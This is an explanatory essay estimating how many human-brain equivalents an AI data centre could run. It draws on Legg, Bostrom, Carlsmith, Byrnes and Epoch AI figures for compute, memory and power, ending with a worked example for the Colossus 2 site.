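# How much more capable than a human brain a data centre of AI chips could be

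## The comparison between a brain and a data centre

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. The largest data centres for artificial intelligence hold thousands of cabinets of specialised chips and draw close to a gigawatt, about fifty million times as much power. Nobody yet knows how much of that hardware it takes to do what one brain does. If a single cabinet turned out to be enough, the first machine to match a person would have thousands of spare cabinets around it almost from the day it existed. Its owner might use them to make the machine think faster, to make it smarter, or to run many copies of it. Philosophers and AI researchers have written since the 1990s about how far each of these could go, what such a system could do, and whether people could keep control of it, and they still disagree widely.

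Shane Legg co-founded the AI company Google DeepMind and is its chief AGI scientist. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system about as capable as a typical human across most cognitive tasks. In December 2025, Hannah Fry, who hosts the company's podcast, asked him whether AI would go beyond AGI to superintelligence, a system that far exceeds humans at nearly all such tasks. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg replied that he thought it would, "based on computation", and compared a brain with a data centre on four measures. The ratios in the last column are calculated from his figures.

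| Measure | Brain | Data centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | about 20 watts | 200 megawatts | 10 million |
| Weight | a few pounds | several million pounds | about 1 million |
| Signal frequency | 100 to 200 hertz | 10 billion hertz | 50 to 100 million |
| Signal speed | 30 metres per second | 300,000 kilometres per second | 10 million |

Legg put the gap at six, seven, maybe eight orders of magnitude on every measure, or a factor of between a million and a hundred million. He said human intelligence was "absolutely not" going to be the upper limit. People cannot outrun a dragster, lift more than a crane or see further than the Hubble telescope, and he expects machines to surpass them at reasoning too.

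The philosopher Nick Bostrom made much the same comparison before the interview, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on the book, Bostrom estimated that digital components run ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. Legg's ratios are five to ten times higher. Much of that difference probably arises because the two men had different neurons and wires in mind, and it shows roughly how imprecise these numbers are.

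### The hardware

The basic part of an AI data centre is the accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), though Google designs its own kind, the TPU. A neural network is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and running one means multiplying and adding those numbers in a fixed pattern to turn an input into an output. Engineers therefore rate an accelerator by its floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is one multiplication or addition. A current accelerator does a few thousand trillion operations per second.

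The chip also has to fetch the parameters from memory before it can multiply them, and it has to fetch them repeatedly when it produces text. The memory has to be large enough to hold the model and fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, so FLOP/s alone can overstate how much a machine gets done, sometimes by a lot.

The largest models do not fit on one accelerator, so manufacturers build racks, which are cabinets of accelerators wired together closely enough to run a single large model. One common design holds 72 GPUs. A data centre is a building or campus with many racks, plus their power supply, cooling and network. Data moves between racks far more slowly than within one, typically by a factor of ten or more, which matters when comparing the whole building to a single brain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* treats internal communication as a measure in its own right. TEPS,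 or traversed edges per second, is a benchmark of how quickly a machine can move information internally, and a machine with plenty of FLOP/s may still do badly on it.

Operators use this hardware for training and inference. During training, a great many racks work together on one model for weeks or months, gradually adjusting its parameters as they process a vast body of text and other data. Inference means running the finished model, which usually needs only one rack. A company that has trained a model on thousands of racks can then use the same racks to run many thousands of copies of it, because one rack can run many copies at once.

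An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and its own context (the text it is working on). Language models read and write in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. An instance normally writes tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before, and this limits its serial speed. A rack can run many instances efficiently at once, because each fetch of the model's parameters serves all of them. A rack that writes 10,000 tokens a second might be running 200 instances at 50 tokens a second each. The operator can run fewer instances, each somewhat faster, but cannot make a single instance write 10,000 tokens a second. Throughput, the total output of all instances, is therefore a poor guide to the speed of any one instance, and "one rack equals one brain" could mean several different things.

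### Inputs and ability

All four of Legg's ratios describe what goes into a machine, whereas Fry had asked what it would be able to do.

If a rack that draws 100 kilowatts did the work of one brain, Legg's 200 megawatts would run 2,000 such racks, or somewhat fewer after cooling. This equivalence is assumed to keep the arithmetic simple, and a rack may turn out to do much more or much less. On this assumption, the data centre would draw ten million times as much power as a brain but do only about 2,000 times as much work, because silicon would use about 5,000 times as much energy for the same work.

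In 2011 Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute discussed Tianhe-1A, a Chinese machine that was then the most powerful supercomputer. According to Slashdot's *New Hardware Needed For Future Computational Brain*, which reported his remarks, it performed 2.57 thousand trillion operations a second and used four megawatts, 200,000 times the power of a brain, but still had trouble with vision, motion and "common sense". One AI chip now performs about as many operations a second, though on lower-precision numbers, and models that run on a handful of such chips can describe a photograph quite well. Software and training account for most of the change since 2011.

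The four ratios cannot be multiplied together, because weight and power both reflect the data centre's size, and frequency and signal speed both affect how quickly it works. Neither frequency nor signal speed converts directly into speed of thought. A wire may change state ten billion times a second, but a large model may need hundreds of billions of operations to produce one token. Signals in a data centre also have to travel hundreds of metres, compared with about fifteen centimetres in a head, which reduces the advantage in signal speed by a factor of a thousand or more.

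Yorick Wilks, a computer scientist who worked on language, objected more broadly to arguments from speed. In a lecture for Gresham College in London, Wilks (2019) argued that enough parallel hardware can always raise raw speed, but recognising a pattern depends on efficient indexing and retrieval, so it is "hard to relate speed as such" to any advance in a program's intelligence. This seems too strong as a general rule, since someone with a year to think about a problem will usually do better than someone with an afternoon. The objection does hold against the ratios, though, because a program with a bad method may still do badly when it runs ten million times faster.

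The largest omission from the comparison is how the system would be designed. Joseph Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, estimates the FLOP/s that would match a brain, but says explicitly that this much computing power only has to be enough in principle. How anyone would build or train the system is a separate matter. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about search, the process of trying out possible solutions. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Legg co-wrote this long Google DeepMind report, which was published in June 2026 and has since been revised.) According to the report, simply giving brute-force search more computing power fails in chess and virtually all other domains beyond toy problems, and the breakthroughs have come from searching more efficiently.

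Legg allows for this, since he expects machines to go far beyond people "as our understanding of how to build intelligent systems develops", and 200 megawatts of power does not provide that understanding. Earlier in the interview he also said that a superintelligence might not be much better than humans at some tasks, perhaps because of their computational complexity. The comparison does support the more modest claim that the human brain is unlikely to be the best thinker physics permits. The brain, at 1.4 kilograms and 20 watts, is limited by the size of the skull and the energy the body can supply, and a data centre is free of both limits.

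### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom's book divides superintelligence into three forms, which correspond to three ways of using extra hardware. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. His example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to think as the original does. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces his passage in which an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed amount to about four and a half years of human thinking, which is enough time for a thesis.

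A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. To meet Bostrom's threshold, the whole must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains, according to Leo and Pablo's entry *Collective superintelligence* in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. Companies and academic fields come closest today, but they don't qualify because they are among the current systems that a collective superintelligence must outperform. A hundred thousand instances of a human-level model, organised as one research institute, could qualify.

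A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, though it need not be faster or better at the things they already do. Bostrom explains the idea by comparing humans with other animals. A chimpanzee that thought ten thousand times faster would presumably still not work out algebra.

Grace illustrates the difference between speed and numbers with an internet search. Someone who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. Collective work also needs more communication and a task that can be split into parts. Grace tentatively concludes that a speed intelligence can do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well. Her one counterexample is that groups often combine different knowledge and approaches, though a single fast system might also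 try varied approaches in turn. The differences between forms of intelligence may matter less in the longer run. In Bostrom's view, each form could eventually produce the others, which he calls having the same "indirect reach".

The owner of a data centre cannot choose freely among these forms, however. Adding racks allows more instances to run, but does not in general make any one instance much faster. Nor does running more copies of the same system make the individual model more intelligent, as Genewein and colleagues note, though the copies might still staff a large and very capable organisation. More hardware therefore lends itself most readily to the collective form. Yet quality could be more valuable. Bostrom (2009) suggested in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, that the qualitative advantages of machine minds may matter more than their processing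 power and memory.

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence that grow with computing power. The last column below roughly matches these advantages to Bostrom's forms and is not part of their list.

| Advantage | What it consists of | Form it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Taking in several books in seconds; acting on the world at high bandwidth, given suitable sensors and actuators | Speed |
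| Internal processing speed | More steps of thought in the same time, or more lines of thought in parallel | Speed, perhaps quality |
| Working memory and memorisation | Holding far more in mind than a person can; memorising large parts of the internet, as current systems already do | Quality |
| Substrate independence | Moving to a faster or more efficient computer, possibly while running | Speed |
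| Lossless replication | Copying a system together with everything it has learned; saving, halting and restarting copies as needed | Collective |
| Sharing of experience | Storing and replaying one another's records; among identical instances, pooling the raw learning signal | Collective |

They use "computing power" to mean effective compute, which is raw computation multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. They estimate that each year hardware per dollar improves by a factor of 1.5, investment grows by a factor of 2.5 and algorithms improve by a factor of 3. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25, which they round down to about ten. If the threefold gain in algorithms applied equally to running models, a rack that could run one human-level instance this year could run three next year with no new chips.

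Some of the entries may be drawbacks as well as advantages. Genewein and colleagues cite an argument by N. Lawrence that people think in deep abstractions because they can take in and give out so little information. A machine that can exchange much more information has less need of such abstractions and might never form them. Training on human writing seems to pass on at least some of them, but it is unclear whether it passes on enough. Genewein and colleagues also grant that analogue computation could in principle be more energy-efficient than digital.

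### How high the bar for superintelligence stands

Legg told Fry that he had tried several times to define superintelligence and that every attempt had significant problems. Definitions in the literature differ mainly in whom the machine must outperform. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains, which compares the machine with individuals.

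*From AGI to ASI* sets a much higher standard. It defines AGI as a system about as intelligent as a single human, performing at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. It defines ASI as a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and in virtually all domains of human activity. The paper's example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of a research field or a large corporation, working on a single problem for ten years. An ASI must reliably outperform such groups, and in less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more". The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence and give it the problem. A system that only matched human experts in every field would fall between the two definitions.

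This bar implies a rough quantity of work. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years do 200,000 expert-years of work, and the machine has about one year to do the same. If the work divided perfectly, which it never does, that would take 200,000 expert-level instances at human speed, or 20,000 at ten times human speed. A data centre with 5,000 racks would have a fortieth of the capacity required if each rack did the work of one expert at human speed, and two and a half times the capacity required if each did the work of a hundred.

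## What counts as the equivalent of one human brain

Whether a data centre with 5,000 racks meets that threshold depends mostly on how much work one rack does compared with one person. The comparison can use arithmetic operations per second, memory and the speed at which information moves inside the machine, or the tasks the machine completes. These measures give answers that differ by a factor of hundreds or more, so a claim that a machine "equals a human brain" means little without a stated measure.

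The most thorough work on the first measure is Carlsmith's (2020) report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He consulted more than 30 experts on how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can, given the right software. He compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only other bridge on the river has 100,000 bricks. That many bricks would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer. If the old bridge is steel, it is unclear what number of bricks would be "equivalent" to it. Carlsmith thinks "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" is unclear in much the same way, so his numbers are estimates of what would be enough.

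### Raw computation

Carlsmith used four methods and gave most weight to the one he calls mechanistic, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. The estimate depends heavily on how much detail is needed. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating the brain's individual molecules would take 10^43 FLOP/s, which is far beyond any computer. Carlsmith assumes that a process inside a cell affects a task only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model has to reproduce those signals but can skip most of the chemistry.

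Most of these signals are spikes, brief electrical pulses that a neuron sends along a fibre to its junctions with other neurons, called synapses. A spike that arrives at a synapse pushes the next neuron towards firing or away from it. The core of the estimate is a product of three numbers:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × operations per spike

The brain has about 10^11 neurons with roughly 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10^14 to 10^15 synapses in all. Carlsmith uses an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second. Multiplying the number of synapses by this rate gives 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals per second. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of only 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, which rules out the rate of about 100 that several earlier estimates assumed.

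The third number is less certain. In the simplest model, each arrival requires one addition, because the spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount set by the synapse's strength. Carlsmith's high figure is 100 operations, which includes 40 to model how the effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, plus a margin for other complications. The full range is then 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and taking the middle of each factor's range in orders of magnitude gives 10^15.

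The estimate also has to cover what determines whether a neuron fires and how synapses change as the brain learns. Carlsmith allows 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron for firing, which again comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He allows up to 100 operations per spike arrival for learning. He guesses that other signalling, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, would add little, since most of it is slower or less precise than spikes. The close match between these ranges is weaker evidence than it looks, because Carlsmith says he did not choose the high and low ends independently.

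Nobody can yet check such a model against a working nervous system. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, no simulation yet behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

The estimate could be too low. If a model must update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives, it needs 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even without further detail. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) used a neural network to predict the behaviour of a single detailed model neuron, and the network needed about 10^10 FLOP/s. Doing the same for all of the brain's roughly 10^11 neurons would take about 10^21 FLOP/s.

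The estimate could also be far too high, as Carlsmith shows by applying the method to a computer chip. The V100, a GPU common in data centres at the time, has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might assume one operation per transistor per tick and arrive at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, 200,000 times what it can do. The method may overestimate brains in a similar way. The activity of a local network of thousands of neurons can often be described with about ten variables, so modelling every neuron separately may be unnecessary. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more persuasive, though he notes that it is generally easier to show that a given amount of computation is enough than that it is necessary.

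The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's work takes 10^9 calculations per second, assuming that it detects edges and motion. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so it would need 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second. But the retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and signalling when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully use perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

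Carlsmith also applied the method to the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and uses about 10^9 operations per picture. At ten pictures a second, roughly the human rate, it needs 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith guessed that a classifier as good as a person would need 100 times as much, and that such classification takes up 1% of the visual cortex. The visual cortex holds 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. He calls these guesses "very made-up", and other plausible values give anything from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17.

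The limit method uses physics to estimate an upper limit on the computation needed to match a brain. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain's 20 watts is therefore enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so an ideal computer running on 20 watts could perform at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or about 10^19 with multiplier circuits of current design. This is not a strict bound on what it takes to match a brain, since the brain may not perform anything like a FLOP and computation can in theory avoid nearly all erasure. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were still confident that matching a brain takes far less computation than this limit.

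The communication method, which Carlsmith covers only briefly, infers computing capacity from how much information a system moves internally. Paul Christiano, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, loosely estimated that the brain's internal communication was comparable to a V100 chip's or worse, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts calculated a much higher figure.

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
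|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Synapses, firing rate, operations per spike | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional (retina) | Moravec's estimate for edges and motion | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional (retina) | Neural networks that predict retinal output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional (visual cortex) | An image classifier | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | Energy cost of erasing bits | at most about 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
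| Communication | Comparison with a V100 | 10^14 or less |
| Communication | Messages between neurons | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith thinks that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. He restates this view in a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). He stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards lower numbers.

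His two figures, 10^15 and 10^21 operations per second, differ by a factor of a million. A current accelerator performs a few times 10^15 operations per second, so on his best guess a single chip has more than enough arithmetic for one brain. At 10^21, one brain would need several hundred thousand accelerators, roughly a large data centre. The arithmetic in such a data centre could therefore match anything from about one brain to about a million. Most of the probability lies towards the 10^15 end, which means more brains per data centre.

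### Memory and communication

These figures assume that the machine has as much memory as it needs and can access it quickly enough. Carlsmith makes that assumption to consider the arithmetic separately, and warns that his estimates don't directly show which actual computers could match a person.

The brain stores much of what it has learned in the strengths of its synapses. Estimates of how much information a synapse's strength can hold range from a fraction of a bit to around five bits, so one byte (eight bits) per synapse is fairly generous. That comes to 100 terabytes for 10^14 synapses, or 1,000 terabytes for 10^15. A current accelerator holds a few hundred gigabytes. At the lower figure, a synapse-by-synapse copy of a brain would fill several hundred accelerators, or several racks, even though one accelerator might do arithmetic fast enough to run it.

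Engineers can sometimes trade off memory against computation. Eugene Izhikevich's very large brain simulation would have needed 10,000 terabytes of memory to store the strength of every synapse. He did not have that much, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step, which took a lot more computation.

Counted by memory, the first brain-equivalent would need several racks, but the next few hundred would need very little more hardware. The several hundred accelerators needed to hold one brain-sized network would have enough computing power, at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, to run several hundred or more instances of it. The instances could share the stored synapses, much as instances of a language model share its parameters. However, they would all start as copies of the same mind, and anything they learned separately would need additional storage.

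Memory also has to be in the right place at the right time. The TEPS (traversed edges per second) benchmark times a search through a large random network of points and links, which forces the computer to pass information along every link. AI Impacts treats neurons as the points and synapses as the links, so that each spike arriving at a synapse counts as one traversal:

TEPS = 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14

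The top computer in the benchmark's November 2014 ranking, a supercomputer called Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, scored 2.3 × 10^13, just above the bottom of the brain's range. AI Impacts gives some reasons to think that communication constrains brains as well as computers. At least 10% of the brain's energy probably goes on sending signals over distance, and the number of connections a machine needs grows faster than its number of processors.

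The comparison is rough. A neuron has thousands of connections, whereas a point in the benchmark has about 32 on average. But the brain's connections may be more local than random ones, which would make them easier for a computer to handle. It is also unclear how much the result adds to Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate, because both start by multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate. Carlsmith then allows 1 to 100 operations for each spike, while the conversion from TEPS uses the ratio found in eight top supercomputers, which had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every traversal per second. That ratio depends on how engineers chose to build supercomputers and may have little to do with brains, so the higher figure it produces deserves less weight.

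### Work done

The third measure counts some hardware as one brain-equivalent if a system running on it completes the same tasks as a person, to the same standard and in the same time. This may suit someone who wants to know what a data centre could accomplish, regardless of how it compares with a brain on the inside. Carlsmith's examples of suitable tasks include writing code to solve a complex software problem within an hour, and reviewing a *Nature* submission as well as an average peer reviewer would, within a week.

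What counts as the equivalent of one human brain depends heavily on the task. Christiano pointed out in 2018 that a program much smaller than an insect's brain can beat any human at chess. He thought science probably makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but that it was unclear how much better. Even within image recognition, the comparison depends on the images. In a 2018 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, neural networks were over five percentage points more accurate than people at identifying objects shown for a fifth of a second, but people generally did better once the experimenters distorted the pictures.

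Suppose, for illustration, that an instance of a language model in 2026 writes 50 tokens a second. It could write a thousand-word version of the *Nature* review in under half a minute. If a human reviewer spends eight hours on the job, the instance is about 1,000 times as fast, or perhaps 100 times if we include the time it takes to read the paper and reason about it. At the lower speed, a rack running 200 instances would do the work of 20,000 reviewers, provided the reviews are good enough. But if the paper has a subtle flaw that a specialist would catch and the model reliably misses, the rack can't replace even one reviewer, and adding more instances won't help.

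An average over many tasks would hide this. Most jobs need several abilities together, and a system that lacks one of them may need a person to work with it, however quickly it does the rest. It therefore makes more sense to state how many people's work a rack does at a specific job than how many humans it equals.

The choice of human also matters. Carlsmith treats all human brains as roughly alike at the precision of his estimates, because brain size varies only about twofold. Matching the mathematician John von Neumann would therefore take about the same FLOP/s as matching a person of median ability. Their mathematical output differed by much more than twofold, and a single hardware figure cannot explain that difference.

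### Whether one graphics card is enough

Steven Byrnes (2023), who studies the brain for AI safety research, uses von Neumann as the standard for his estimate in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He supposes that researchers have known for about three years how to build an AI that does science as well as von Neumann did, and have spent that time making it efficient. He gives a 75% chance that a gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could then run the AI at human speed. The card performs about 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, less than a tenth of Carlsmith's best guess.

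Byrnes begins with Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate and lowers each factor. He prefers 10^14 synapses to 10^15, because many neurons have far fewer synapses than the large cells of the cortex, and he thinks one operation per spike is enough. These changes bring the total down to between 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s. He would then cut it by perhaps another factor of 100, because programmers who understood the brain's methods could carry them out directly on a chip instead of simulating neurons. He compares this to imitating the Super Nintendo, a 1990 console that ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer struggled to make a perfectly faithful imitation run on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster, but in the 1990s imitations that were good enough to play ran on 25-megahertz machines. Byrnes admits he gives no real justification for the factor of 100, and his conclusion does not need it.

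For memory, he ignores the number of synapses and asks how much a person knows. He supposes that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores the sort of thing a language model also stores, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip. From the size of language models, he guesses that this would compress to about 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold 10^11 bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes, one ten-thousandth of the synapse-based figure. As a check, a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate about 10 gigabytes. The RTX 4090 could read all of it 100 times a second.

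This leaves about a thousand synapses for each bit of knowledge. Byrnes suggests that synapses calculate as well as store, so a fact used in a thousand different calculations may need a thousand synapses. He loosened his estimate in 2024 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who was said to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, and is now comfortable only with an upper limit of about 100 gigabytes. A memory near that limit would not fit in the 16 gigabytes he had assumed for the PC, and the card could read it only ten times a second, but he stands by his original probabilities.

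Jacob Cannell, who also writes on brains and AI hardware, thinks the job would take around 1,000 GPUs because of memory. As Byrnes quotes him, a GPU of about 2022 could perform up to 10^15 low-precision operations a second but fetch only about 10^12 bytes a second from its memory, so it had to do around 1,000 operations per byte fetched to run at full speed. In the brain, synapses both store information and compute with it, so nothing has to be fetched. Cannell objected to a draft of Byrnes's argument because he thinks a system that stores its knowledge in less space must do more computation to use it.

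Byrnes compared the brain with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. He estimated that passing one step of text forwards and backwards through the model takes about 3 × 10^11 operations. If a tenth of a 10^14 FLOP/s cortex does similar work, and a thought lasts 0.3 seconds, the brain uses 3 × 10^12 operations per thought. GPT-3 seems to use a tenth as much computation, even though its storage is far more compact. The comparison is very loose because it equates one step of GPT-3 with one human thought. If a thought were equivalent to ten steps, GPT-3's advantage would disappear.

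Cannell and Byrnes also disagree about language models. Cannell found it implausible that a model could hold 100 times as much linguistic information as a person, because people are more capable. Byrnes replied that people excel mostly at working out how to do things they do not yet know how to do, and that this ability does not depend on knowing more facts.

Other people infer high figures from the brain's energy efficiency. Saving energy was a strong evolutionary advantage, so the brain may already compute nearly as much as physics allows on 20 watts. The physicist Anthony Aguirre made a similar argument on the forecasting site Metaculus, saying he would be surprised if biology had not come within a couple of orders of magnitude of Landauer's limit. The median estimate from 108 forecasters there was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for an AI on a par with humans, five years after its first demonstration.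 Byrnes answers that much of the brain's energy isn't used for computing. A neuron uses energy along the entire length of its fibre just to carry a spike from one end to the other. A single spike in the cortex uses roughly ten billion times the energy scale at which Landauer's limit applies, and he doubts that each spike does the equivalent of millions of necessary operations.

Even if the brain is so efficient that no machine could do the same work on much less than 20 watts, a data centre can supply far more power than that. A machine that needed 1,000 times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs about two dollars an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Efficiency therefore affects how many brain-equivalents a site can power more than whether it can run one.

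The evidence does not settle much between Byrnes and Cannell. Byrnes's figure is for a mature algorithm that nobody has yet written, and his main doubt is that researchers may miss some important principle the brain uses and make up for it with scale. Current practice looks closer to that scenario, since the largest models do not fit on one accelerator, let alone a gaming card. A rack is therefore a reasonable working assumption for early systems. If Byrnes is right about later ones, they could run on hardware that millions of people can buy, which would make them much harder to regulate.

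### Hardware without the right algorithm

Critics have long objected that matching the brain's hardware proves nothing without the right program. They raised this objection against Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who based their forecasts of AI on when computers would match the brain, though both recognised that software was a separate problem. Carlsmith leaves software out of his estimates and adds that human-level AI need not arrive soon even if his best guesses are right.

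The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performed about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020, some 400 times his best guess for a brain, but, as with Tianhe-1A in 2011, nobody knew how to make it do what a person does. Hardware that can run a system also may not be enough to create it. The image classifier ResNet-152 takes about 10^10 operations to classify a picture, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as many.

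People seem to need much less computation to train than AI does, relative to the computation they use for work. Byrnes points out that bringing up a 20-year-old engineer uses about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, put the corresponding ratio for AI at several hundred million. Byrnes has no good explanation for the gap. If training AI continues to take so much computation, the first human-level system will probably come from an owner with far more hardware than one copy needs.

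Hardware estimates are still useful despite this objection. Training turns computing power and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand, so more hardware makes it easier to find the right program, though it does not guarantee success. Even before anyone has that program, the estimates can be used to work out how many copies of it existing machines could run. They are also evidence against the claim that human-level AI would need an impossible amount of electricity, which would be true only if nearly all of Carlsmith's ranges were far too low.

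The objection does show that the amount of hardware equivalent to one brain depends on the program it runs. The first program to match a person might need 100 times as much hardware as an efficient one. If the threefold yearly gain in algorithms also applied to running the program, the same work would need a hundredth of the hardware after a little over four years.

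## How many brain-equivalents a data centre could hold

Working through one rack and one site shows which assumptions matter most to the number of brains a data centre could hold.

### The rack and the site

The example rack is the GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors. Its maker, NVIDIA, advertises 3.6 × 10^17 operations a second for numbers stored in 16 bits. That figure relies on sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, and it applies only to models with enough zeros in the right places. Without the shortcut, the rate is half as high, or 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI hardware, lists 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s for each GPU, which gives the same total for 72 GPUs.

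Together, the GPUs have 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, and the links between them carry 130 terabytes a second. NVIDIA puts the rack's power consumption at about 120 kilowatts. The datasheet *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* from Supermicro, which sells such racks, gives 125 to 135 kilowatts, and the example uses the higher figure.

The site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that works out the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company filings, estimates in *Colossus 2* (2026) that the site's computing hardware can draw 946 megawatts, excluding cooling. Colossus 2 no longer ranks first for power. A site in New Carlisle that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses had about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). But a report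 from the same month, listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, still calls Colossus 2 the world's largest by computing capacity. The two rankings can differ because some chips do more work per watt than others.

946 megawatts would power about 7,000 racks that draw 135 kilowatts each. Together they would perform 1.26 × 10^21 FLOP/s and hold 94,000 terabytes in fast memory.

The owner's filing for its stock market listing describes about 110,000 GB200 GPUs at the site and at least 330,000 of its successor, the GB300. At 72 to a rack, that makes roughly 6,100 racks. The filing gives about 830 megawatts for these, and the remaining power presumably goes to networking and other equipment. Both types of rack have the same 16-bit speed, so the site performs about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and the round figure of 7,000 racks overstates its speed by about 15%. Epoch AI's figure of 2.2 × 10^21 operations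 a second is for 8-bit numbers, which these chips process twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

### Dividing by each measure

For each measure, the table divides the figures for the rack and the site by the figure for one brain. The range for the brain's arithmetic, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, comes from Carlsmith's mechanistic method.

| Measure | One brain | Brains per rack | Brains per 7,000 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
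| Arithmetic, low end | 10^13 FLOP/s | 18,000 | 126 million |
| Arithmetic, Carlsmith's best guess | 10^15 FLOP/s | 180 | 1.3 million |
| Arithmetic, high end | 10^17 FLOP/s | 1.8 | 13,000 |
| Memory, 10^14 synapses | 100 terabytes | 0.13 | 940 |
| Memory, 10^15 synapses | 1,000 terabytes | 0.013 | 94 |
| Power | 20 watts | 6,750 | 47 million |

On Carlsmith's best guess of the arithmetic needed to match a brain, one rack can do enough for 180 brains. A rack equals roughly one brain only if the true requirement is near the top of the range of estimates.

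The memory rows are for different brains, each with its own synapses. If copies of a single mind share one set of synapses, eight racks with a combined 107 terabytes of memory could run about 1,400 copies at 10^15 FLOP/s each. This requires the racks to exchange data quickly enough to act as one machine. The site has room for 875 groups of eight racks, which brings the total back to 1.3 million copies.

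If a person's knowledge would compress to about 10 gigabytes, as Byrnes guessed, the site could hold 9.4 million different people. The estimates based on memory run from 94 to 9.4 million, a wider range than those based on arithmetic. Newer hardware would change the estimates much less. According to NVIDIA, a GB300 rack has 20 terabytes of GPU memory, which would raise the figure of 940 to 1,400.

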